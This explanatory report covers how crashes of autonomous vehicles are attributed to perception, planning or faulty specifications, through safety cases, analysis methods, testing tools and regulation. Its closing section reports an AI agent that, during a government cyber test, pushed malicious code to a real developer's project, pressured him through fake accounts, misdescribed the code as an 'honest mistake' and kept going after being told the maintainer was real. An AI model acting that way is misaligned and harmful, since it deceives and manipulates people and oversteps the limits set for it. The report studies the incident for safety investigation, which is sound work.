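### Claims, arguments and evidence

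A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. A company might claim that its car can stop within 40 metres and offer tests on a dry track as evidence. It would then have to argue that those tests are a good guide to how the car stops on wet roads.

Engineers often arrange the claims in a safety case as a tree. In goal structuring notation, a standard way of drawing one, they break the main goal into more detailed goals until each links directly to evidence, as *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes. Others write the case as an essay. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) points out that people who never write a safety case still have reasons for thinking their system is safe, but keep them in their heads. Investigators cannot check unwritten reasons after a crash.

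The main American standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which is voluntary and covers autonomous vehicles. Koopman, who criticised Cruise's and Waymo's explanations, led the drafting. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), UL 4600 provides criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. It also gives long lists of topics for the company to consider, but it sets no maximum crash rate. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that whoever creates the case also has to define what "safe" means. This lets the standard cover very different vehicles, but two companies can both follow it while promising different levels of safety.

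### A car at a railway crossing

In this invented example, a robotaxi approaches a railway crossing at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. The crossing has flashing red lights but no barriers. The company's main claim is that its cars will never be on the tracks when a train arrives, and three narrower claims support it:

- Detecting the signal: the software recognises flashing lights from at least 60 metres away in daylight, including low sun.
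  - Argument: the car needs 45 metres to stop, made up of 7.5 metres in the half second before it brakes and 37.5 metres of braking at 3 m/s².
  - Evidence: recordings of 2,000 approaches to crossings.
- Choosing to stop: once the software has recognised the lights, the planner always stops the car before the tracks.
  - Argument: the simulated approaches cover the full range of speeds and traffic that the car will meet.
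  - Evidence: 50,000 simulations in which the planner receives correct information about the lights.
- The stopping rule: a car that stops for flashing lights, and otherwise drives on, will stay out of the way of trains.
  - Argument: the lights start flashing 20 seconds before a train arrives, and a car crosses the tracks in about two.
  - Evidence: the railway's timing records.

The table describes three incidents in which a car is on the tracks as a train approaches.

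| Incident | The car's records | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives through the flashing lights with the sun low behind them | Lights first detected at 20 metres | Detecting the signal |
| The car slows down, then speeds up and crosses | Lights detected at 85 metres, but the planner chose to cross because a van was close behind | Choosing to stop |
| Traffic stops ahead, trapping the car on the tracks, and then the lights start flashing | Lights off when the car drove on, and the queue ahead detected correctly | The stopping rule |

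In the last incident, the car followed its rule exactly, but the company had forgotten to require enough room on the far side of the tracks.

The exact wording of the claims determines how investigators classify the other two incidents. If the company had allowed its cars to cross whenever braking might cause a rear-end collision, the planner would have complied with that rule when it crossed in front of the van, and the fault would lie in the rule.

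The words "including low sun" have a similar effect. They stop the company from describing a known blind spot as part of the design, even though ISO's definition of intended behaviour would allow it. If the company had left low sun out of the detection claim, it would have needed another claim to explain why its cars could drive safely in low sun, and the first incident would have refuted that claim instead.

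### Finding a false claim before a crash

Companies can also test their claims while the cars are in service. A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that UL 4600 already includes these indicators.

Suppose the company claims that on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches to a flashing signal, its cars will be less than 60 metres away when they first detect the lights. Its fleet makes 40,000 such approaches in a month, so the threshold allows four late detections. The company finds 11. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding 11 or more would be only about 0.3%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The company should treat the claim as false, even if all 11 cars detected the lights with more than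 45 metres left and stopped in time.

The company also has to count signals that its software missed completely. These do not appear in the software's list of detections, but the company could find them by comparing its cars' routes with the railway's records of when the lights were flashing.

An indicator that detects a wrong rule is harder to design. If the company counts only the times its cars disobey the stopping rule, it will miss the car trapped by the queue, because that car obeyed the rule. The company needs to measure the outcome instead, for example by counting every car that stops on the tracks for any reason.

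In a related distinction, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Waymo engineers Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, calls collision counts "lagging indicators" and measurements from earlier in the chain of causes "leading indicators". Waymo used something like a leading indicator in October 2025, when its engineers noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often and traced the school bus defect. But Waymo has published no threshold for how often this may happen, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase contradicted an existing claim or whether Waymo had never made one.

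### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has published the outline of its safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* divides this into five principles, which mean roughly the following:

- Proficient: the vehicle drives safely in normal operation.
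- Fail-safe: it remains safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company finds and corrects safety problems.
- Resilient: the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company itself deserves trust.

At this level, the outline separates malfunctions from other failures, but it doesn't distinguish poor perception from a bad rule. A truck that missed the crossing lights and a truck that stopped on the tracks behind a queue would both count as not proficient. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the more detailed claims underneath. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* notes that Aurora's public version gives no evidence for its claims.

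Waymo's method deals with intended behaviour more directly. For each criterion that a new software release should meet, Favarò and colleagues require one claim that the criterion is reasonable and another that credible evidence shows the software meets it. The evidence was wrong if the car fails to meet a reasonable criterion on the road, and the criterion was wrong or incomplete if the car meets it but still drives dangerously.

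*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a later paper by Waymo engineers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, lists the company's twelve criteria for approving a release. It includes "insufficiency of specification" among the causes of hazards that engineers must look for. It also describes turning traffic laws into testable requirements, then comparing the cars' predicted compliance with a target, such as a success rate per encounter. The law on stopping for school buses would suit this method. Another criterion covers missing or incomplete requirements, which engineers look for by comparing what the cars should do with what they actually do or are likely to do.

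That comparison would not reveal a bad rule, because a car that obeys one matches its intended behaviour perfectly.

In a 2023 paper, Waymo explains that its collision-avoidance tests cover how a car responds to conflicts that other road users start. Like the driver model Waymo cited after the Santa Monica collision, these tests therefore do not assess whether the car should already have slowed down. The paper also gives limiting speed where something blocks the view as an example of a safety measure, so Waymo had considered this kind of rule almost three years before the collision. The company has not published its own rule.

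A missed target does not necessarily stop a release. Waymo's Safety Board considers the results for all twelve criteria together, and no criterion has formal priority. However, Waymo says that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

### Hazards without a broken part

A claim tree contains only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when every part works. Analysts using it follow four steps:

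1. They name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car on the tracks when a train arrives.
2. They map who or what gives instructions, and what information comes back. For a robotaxi, this includes the planner, remote assistants, the engineers who write the rules, the managers who approve them and the regulator.
3. They work out when each instruction would be unsafe.
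4. They look for reasons why someone, or some part of the software, might give that unsafe instruction.

In the third step, analysts check four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe. At the crossing, these might be:

| Problem with the instruction | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Missing | Does not brake for the flashing lights |
| Given when it is dangerous | Drives onto the tracks behind a queue |
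| Given at the wrong time | Brakes too late to stop before the tracks |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Releases the brakes after one train, with another coming the other way |

The queue and the second train are dangerous even if nothing has broken and the software follows its rules. The company could add both to its safety case before a car reached a crossing.

The fourth step covers mistaken assumptions as well as bad rules. For the pull-over instruction in Cruise's San Francisco crash, analysts would list both the software's error about the pedestrian's location and the rule that let the car move without locating her.

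Leveson's method for investigating accidents is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Investigators map the same network of instructions and information as it was at the time of the accident. For each person or component, they establish what it was responsible for, what information it had and what it did. They then ask why each decision made sense to the people who made it, given what they knew and the pressures on them.

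A safety case for Uber's test vehicle in the Tempe crash would connect two decisions that look unrelated. Uber made the operator's attention more important by delaying emergency braking to avoid false alarms, but it also made it harder for the operator to pay attention by cutting the crew to one person.

CAST requires investigators to interview the people who made the decisions, but Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did not manage to speak to the two remote operators who had connected to Cruise's car. People may also describe their reasoning as tidier than it was at the time. A decision can make sense to everyone involved and still be unacceptable, so someone has to judge that separately. CAST is good for finding contributing causes, but it does not measure how much each one contributed.

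### How a safety case can mislead

The most serious weakness of a safety case is that it can omit the hazard that later kills someone. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and an independent adviser had not prevented these omissions.

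Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias, because their writers set out to show that a system is safe and look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may apply to Waymo's format. Waymo responded by adding columns for each argument's limitations and for counterarguments, where the writers must explain why they rejected the alternatives. Waymo also has the case written by people who do not run the tests. These measures are sensible, but outsiders cannot judge how well they work without reading what Waymo's staff wrote in those columns.

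Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to test their safety claims. Waymo's 2023 paper describes the method but not the safety case itself, and its 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets. The 2025 paper argues that industry and regulators should first agree on which measurements to use. That is a reasonable argument against setting a common target too early, but it doesn't explain why a company can't publish its own. Without the targets, nobody outside Waymo can determine whether an incident rate refutes one of its claims.

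The usual reply to these objections is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires. Regulators or auditors can read confidential material that the public cannot. Aurora shared its safety case with two federal agencies and several Texas agencies before it removed the human operators from its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. In early 2026, Aurora hired the safety firm Edge Case to evaluate the claims and how they fitted together.

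The value of an audit depends on what the auditors examine. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's processes for managing and assessing the case, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance. That month, Waymo was also replacing the software that had sent its cars past stopped school buses.

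TÜV SÜD also found that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. In its announcement, Waymo wrote that its cars do not rely solely on a remote assistant's input. Two months later in Austin, one of its cars passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it the wrong answer.

TÜV SÜD may still have done its job well, because a company can follow a good process for making claims and still make a false one. To find false claims, auditors would have to test the claims themselves, for instance by choosing their own crossings and checking how the cars behave there. Waymo's engineers have begun to address part of this problem. *Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, proposes a way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim.

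### What the law required by late 2026

As of late 2026, no US federal rule appears to require a safety case. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. In September, the US Department of Transportation published a strategy in which it promised the first federal safety standards for the driving competency of these vehicles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations.

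The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. This matters for attribution because regulators who first read a case after a crash need to be sure that the company has not changed it since the crash.

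Under rules that took effect in April 2026, California requires permit applicants to submit a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and readiness for operation, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The state can also restrict a company's operations without fully suspending its permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. If a company's claim about low sun turned out to be false, the department could restrict driving in those conditions and leave the rest of the permit in place.

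The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation is built around a safety case. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems and show that their tests, including simulations, are credible, according to UN News (2026).

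Britain plans to use the UN regulation when it approves vehicle types. The regulation requires "a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence", according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must also be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The department's draft principles describe this standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The department suggests that officials could use the principles to judge a car's driving after a collision. It still had to consult on the details of authorisation, and planned to have the secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027.

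Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has required manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to give authorities their safety concept and undergo an audit of how they manage safety. These requirements serve much the same purpose as a safety case. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the regulation consistently defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and uses human driving as the baseline. But the review finds it unclear how manufacturers should deal with aspects of safety that accident statistics do not capture. One example would be a car that repeatedly passes stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

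## What the cases share, and how an attribution can be tested

The table covers the main incidents that have both a published explanation and a change made in response. It leaves out open cases, such as Tesla's red-light violations and Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica.

| Incident | What the car sensed | What it decided | What the design intended | Who made the attribution, and to what | What the remedy changed |
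|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian, under changing labels | Kept going, then held back braking | Limited braking, with an operator for emergencies | NTSB: the operator's inattention | Tracking, prediction, braking limits, crew |
| Tesla, rolling stops, 2020 to 2022 | An empty all-way stop | Rolled through | Exactly that | Tesla: the feature's design | Feature switched off |
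| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | An impact, placed on the wrong side | Pulled over, dragging a woman | Stay after a frontal impact, pull over after some others | Exponent, hired by Cruise: the misplaced impact | Collision software |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | A pickup trailing at an angle | Drove into it | Not published | Waymo: wrong prediction | Software, with no details |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | A pole with a low damage score | Pulled over into it | Not published | Waymo: the score and a missing road edge | Software and map |
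| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | A stopped bus it might be blocking | Drove past | Keep out of the way of priority vehicles | Waymo: new predictions and wrong priorities | Priorities |
| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed but kept going | Not published | Waymo: slowing without stopping | Where and when the cars drive |
| Waymo, freeway closures, spring 2026 | Possibly the closures | Drove in | Not published | Waymo: wrong priorities "and/or" poor recognition | Recognition, priorities and speed |

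In four of the eight rows, nobody has published how the software was meant to behave, so an outsider can't tell whether the planner deviated from its specification or followed a bad one. In seven rows, the attribution came from the company that ran or built the software, or from a firm it had hired.

### Why one label rarely fits

Most of these incidents had causes at more than one level. In the Tempe, San Francisco and school bus cases, either better information or a better rule would probably have prevented the harm.

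Simulated crashes follow a similar pattern. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on a testing tool of that name, reports running two older collision-finding tools, which produced 363 collisions. The researchers could not trace 237 of these (65%) to a single component, usually because several components had made errors before the collision.

An error in a crash recording may not have caused the crash, either. The same researchers shifted the predicted paths of other road users by up to half a metre in normal simulated drives. Only about 17% of the drives then failed, so an error of that size usually does no harm.

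The remedy is often better evidence of the cause than the official finding, because a company can describe a cause vaguely but its engineers have to change something specific. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator in its probable cause, while Uber's list of software changes showed what had been wrong with the car. Waymo left the cause field blank for the school buses but described which priority it had changed.

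Engineers do not always repair a failure where it began. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several components even when developers fixed them in a single file. Some remedies, such as Waymo's restriction on driving near floods, avoid the failure instead of repairing it.

The label also depends on what the system was required to do. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers a remotely driven car that brakes suddenly when it loses its connection, so the vehicle behind may hit it. The car has done what its designers wanted, but the paper classes a fallback that can't cope safely with foreseeable situations as an insufficiency of specification. By that standard, Cruise's pullover rule was badly specified. But if the system was only required to pull over after a side impact, the same recording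 shows a perception failure.

### Replacing one component's output with the truth

The simplest way to run the counterfactual test is to feed the car's recordings back into its software, but replace the list of detected objects with an accurate one. If the planner now brakes, poor perception contributed to the crash.

This works only briefly, because once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, and the recorded images stop matching its position. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out that each component may run thousands of times in one test drive, and that its outputs keep changing what the sensors pick up next. A longer test therefore needs a simulator that produces new sensor data as the car moves.

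Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated the method, using the Tempe crash to explain why it is needed. Their tool works in three steps:

1. It gives the planner correct information and makes the car follow the resulting plan exactly. If the violation still happens, the tool attributes it to planning.
2. Otherwise, it corrects perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, and stops at the first correction that prevents the violation.
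3. It then searches for the last moment at which that correction would still have worked. For planning, it looks for the first plan that broke a driving rule.

The tool identifies planning failures by elimination because nobody has a perfect planner to substitute. It therefore gives the same label to a planner that follows a bad rule and one that fails to follow a good rule.

The researchers tested the tool on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It identified the right component for all eight real bugs, but seven of the eight were in planning, so a tool that always output "planning" would have scored 88%. It also identified the right component for every fault the researchers inserted, which is better evidence because those faults were spread across five components.

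Wan and colleagues assume that only one component is at fault, arguing that two independent faults will almost never coincide if a car drives 18,000 miles between disengagements. But the errors in real crashes are often connected. In Tempe, correcting either perception or prediction might have saved Herzberg, because the changing labels had led to bad predictions. Their tool would have tested perception first and stopped without testing prediction.

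Correcting one part at a time can also miss both causes. Suppose the car in the earlier van-and-cyclist example fails to detect the cyclist and also has a collision weight of 100 instead of 1,000.

| What engineers correct | Cost of stopping | Cost of pulling out | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 9.1 | Pulls out |
| Perception only | 22 | 14 | Pulls out |
| Collision weight only | 22 | 10 | Pulls out |
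| Both | 22 | 59 | Stops |

An engineer who tried only the two single corrections would wrongly clear both parts.

The result of such a test also depends on what output is substituted for the component's own. *MoDitector* reran collisions that its tool had attributed to one component, with that component's output corrected. This prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception, 89% of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control. But the "correct" output for planning and control was immediate braking, which prevents most collisions no matter which component made the mistake. By that test, Tempe would count as a planning failure, although the planner had received predictions that showed no conflict. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that counterfactual methods can give too much importance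 to downstream effects in this way.

### Changing the scene and the settings

Engineers can also change the scene and keep the software the same. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that first finds a change to the scene that would have prevented the accident, then looks for a setting inside the car that would also have prevented it.

In one example, a simulated car stopped suddenly in a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked a little like a red light. The tool replayed the drive without the truck, and the car kept moving. It then compared the messages between components in the two runs to find the component where they first diverged, and searched that component's settings for the smallest change that would prevent the stop. The change also had to leave the car's earlier driving almost the same, to rule out settings that avoid accidents by keeping the car from moving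 at all.

The responsible setting was a threshold that made the car brake whenever a neural network estimated a probability above 10% that braking was needed. The truck had raised that estimate to about 20%. In ISO's terms, the truck was the triggering condition, and the insufficiency could be the network's estimate or the designers' decision to brake at 10%.

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, and it found a setting responsible for the accident in 10 of those types. In one, the car had stopped for the wrong traffic light, and the tool prevented this by raising the same threshold from 10% to 90%. A car that requires 90% confidence may drive through real red lights. When the researchers checked the new settings on 200 slightly altered drives, the cars completed more of them, but variations on the same accidents are a weak test for new dangers.

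The two types that the tool could not explain involved missing features. In one, the software had no way to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or rear. The tool can detect a badly chosen number, which is one kind of wrong specification, but not a missing rule.

A good explanation should also predict new failures. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a cause for a failed drive and lists the conditions that should stay the same when the drive is varied. The researchers treat the model's answer only as a candidate and test it in simulation. Investigators could test a company's explanation the same way. If Waymo's cars hit the towed pickup because of the angle between it and the tow truck, other pickups towed at an angle should cause the same error, and pickups towed straight should not.

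### What each tool takes as correct

Other tools compare what the car did with a written standard, so their results depend on which standard they use.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses California's traffic laws and driver's handbook to identify dangerous moments in a recording, then looks for errors in prediction, planning and vehicle control. It found at least one such error in 103 of 110 simulated accidents, and an average of 2.6 kinds per accident. Loss of control was one of them every time, because all the accidents happened in rain or snow. None of its five error categories covers perception.

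Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead used the developer's design documents. After their tool identifies the faulty component, one AI agent reads only the documents and describes what each part of the software should do. Another reads only the code and describes what each part actually does. The tool then looks for differences between the two descriptions. It ranked the faulty section of code among its top five candidates for seven of nine real bugs with this comparison, and for only three without it.

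| Tool | Test set | Result | What it takes as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 8 real bugs, plus inserted faults | Right component every time | Basic driving rules, such as keeping a safe distance |
| *MoDitector* | About 217 simulated collisions per round | Correction prevented 89% to 100% | Immediate braking, for planning and control |
| Feng and colleagues | 144 simulated accidents | Responsible setting for 10 of 12 types | That the car should have avoided the accident |
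| Sun and colleagues | 1,206 simulated accidents with inserted faults | 96% accuracy for prediction, 86% for planning | California's driving rules |
| Zheng and colleagues | 9 real bugs | Right component for 8 | The developer's design documents |

Tesla's rolling-stop code matched its design, so comparing it with Tesla's documents would reveal no fault, while comparing it with traffic law could identify the violation. But a legal standard misses designs that are lawful and still dangerous. For example, Waymo's car would pass a speed-limit check at the point where it hit the child in Santa Monica.

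Zheng and colleagues' tool comes closest to detecting a gap in the specification, because it can mark parts of a design as underspecified. But when the documents are incomplete, it may also infer a missing limit from the failure itself. An investigator should be suspicious of such a limit, since the developer may never have intended it.

*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the requirement is wrong. Its tool rewrites the requirement until the system's recorded behaviour satisfies it, but only after engineers have decided that the requirement is at fault. Without that decision, the tool could "repair" a rule about stopping at stop signs by permitting rolling stops.

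None of these five tools can show by itself that a specification was wrong. That also requires a standard from outside the company's design, such as a law or a judgement about what a careful driver would do.

Most of them also need a system built in stages. For a car driven by one neural network, Feng and colleagues' tool can identify the trigger but not the responsible component. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) offers a partial substitute for networks that still produce a list of objects. In 95.9% of one such network's simulated collisions, the list included the other road user, and the researchers concluded that the weakness was in planning. But they counted an object as detected if the network tracked it at least half the time, and a system can detect an object and still predict the wrong path for it, as happened with Herzberg.

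### What a failed fix shows

Investigators can also check whether incidents stop after a repair. The useful figure is incidents per opportunity, and a short period without incidents proves little. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 stopped school buses in 10,000 encounters, and after an update it passes none in the next 1,000. If the update had no effect, the expected number would be two, and there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none. The fleet would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to bring that chance down to 5%. A fix released just before the summer holidays could appear to work until September because few school buses run in the summer.

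If incidents continue, investigators should count each kind separately. In this invented example, the company believes its cars stop for a bus and then drive off because they prioritize getting out of its way, so it changes that priority. The fleet meets 10,000 buses before the update and 10,000 after.

| Kind of violation | Before | After: right diagnosis, but another cause remains | After: wrong diagnosis or ineffective repair |
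|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, then drove off | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Never slowed down | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The cars' records would show which of the two possibilities in the last column is correct. The repair was ineffective if the cars again determined that they were blocking the bus, and the diagnosis was wrong if they did not.

Waymo's school bus update is harder to interpret because, according to the recall report NHTSA published, it also contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo validated the update before releasing it, but violations continued, so its tests either left out the situations that caused the violations or did not reproduce those situations well enough. NHTSA could usefully examine those tests in its recall query.

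### Who should decide

Companies can test an attribution more easily than outsiders, who usually lack the data. This is partly why Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents. But a company can influence the result without falsifying anything, by choosing which component to correct, how many seconds before the crash to start the test, and whether to try a different rule.

A defect regulator such as NHTSA can demand the company's records, but it can get dangerous cars repaired without settling why they failed.

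As a no-blame investigator, the NTSB tries to prevent future accidents without determining who should be punished or pay. This can make witnesses more willing to describe their own mistakes, and it lets investigators examine decisions made long before a crash. But it does not stop others from assigning blame, as prosecutors did after the Tempe crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a similar role for government-appointed inspectors, who will investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, collect evidence and require people to answer questions, so an inspector could ask who approved a rule and why.

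The inspectors will still depend on companies for some of the evidence, because they cannot rerun the software with only the recording it produced. Ideally, the inspectors would choose the tests, including the starting time and the alternative rules, and the company would run them. The inspectors should also judge whether the specification was adequate, since the company wrote it.

### Engineering cause and legal liability

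A factor is an engineering cause of a crash if changing it would have prevented the harm, and a crash can have many such causes. Liability is a legal judgement about who must pay or face punishment. It also depends on what each party owed to others, what they knew and what the law allows a court to consider.

Legal penalties may not show which part of a system failed. Cruise paid its fines for what it had told officials, so the fines don't show whether perception or the pullover rule was at fault. In Britain, the 2024 Act generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and the company responsible for the car can face regulatory penalties instead. This removes one reason to focus on the person in the seat, though the protection would not have covered the operator of a test car like Uber's.

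Liability can still affect which cause people look for. In many American product liability cases, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A simulation in which a different rule prevents the crash helps show this, so the injured person's lawyers have a reason to test different rules, while a company expecting a lawsuit has a reason to test better perception with the rule unchanged.

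Companies may face similar pressure internally. Wan and colleagues note that separate teams usually develop perception, prediction and planning, and that identifying the faulty component helps a company assign the repair. Each team then has some reason to prefer an explanation that assigns the repair to another team. A wrong specification may not be the responsibility of any of these teams, particularly if managers approved it as a compromise between safety and keeping the cars moving.

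## AI agent incidents in 2026: could the model not tell, or did it act anyway?

In late July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. The project's maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept, was not part of the test, but the agent treated the maintainer as a simulated character in it. Investigators had to work out whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. This is the first counterfactual question, applied to a false belief about a person instead of a missed pedestrian.

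The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. In August, AISI did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

On October 23, 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The two organisations had shared findings as they worked, and each had a stake in the result because AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. AISI also gave the records to METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review.

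### How a test reached a real developer

The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 122 runs of seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

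In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network used software from a public code-sharing site, and chose a project there without adequately checking whether the project was connected to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

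The test also had faults. In some tasks, the instructions ruled out the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it received such instructions, XenoSpectrum reported. AISI said that the lack of an apparent solution had pushed models toward more transgressive approaches, according to Cyber Daily. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It explained that it had not previously been clear that this instruction was needed for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them follow their developers' intentions and limits.

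These are insufficiencies of specification in the test. Correcting them might have prevented the incident, and switching off the internet certainly would have. But they do not explain the agent's response, because an agent that cannot complete a task within its limits can report that and stop. The seven runs on the forbidden route are weaker evidence against the model than they look, since contradictory instructions might lead even a careful agent to assume that the ban was a mistake. But contradictory instructions do not explain why Mythos 5 kept pressing a stranger to accept code that another developer had identified as malicious.

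### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

AISI tested the misunderstanding directly. The full method is in the technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. It relies on a routine feature of long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from that. By editing the summary, the researchers could change what the agent had apparently learned:

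1. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and produced a summary in the usual way.
2. They replaced misleading words, such as "persona" for a real person, with neutral ones.
3. They added between zero and 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the live internet.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns and recorded whether it went on with the attack. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the real internet.
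5. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

The researchers ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model. The method is similar to giving a car's planner an accurate list of objects, and it needs a simulator for the same reason.

After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs. "Continuing" included preparing for an attack as well as attempting one, so these were not necessarily 25 completed attacks. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be somewhat below 100%, but a rate below about 89% would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

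The answer to the first counterfactual question therefore seems to be that correct information would not have stopped Mythos 5. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it outright not to attack, the number of runs in which it continued fell from 25 to three, so the model probably had not simply overlooked the earlier edits. It could read the summary and stop, but a direct prohibition affected it far more than the fact that it would harm someone. Three violations in 25 runs is still a high rate for an explicit ban, although developers would normally put such a ban in the agent's instructions, not in a summary of its own work.

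The replay has two weaknesses as a test of misunderstanding. First, the researchers corrected the facts in the summary but left much of the plan in place, including parts of the attack listed as next steps. Second, the replay began after Mythos 5 had already started acting against the maintainer, and the starting point may affect the result, as it does in car crash investigations. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Knowing the facts did not make Mythos 5 stop in the replay, but it might never have started if it had known them before it chose the project.

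### Right when asked, wrong while working

Mythos 5's actions did not match its answers. A model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence that it uses the same information when it acts. Similarly, a red light on the screen of a Tesla with a learned planner is weak evidence that the planner uses the light to decide how to drive.

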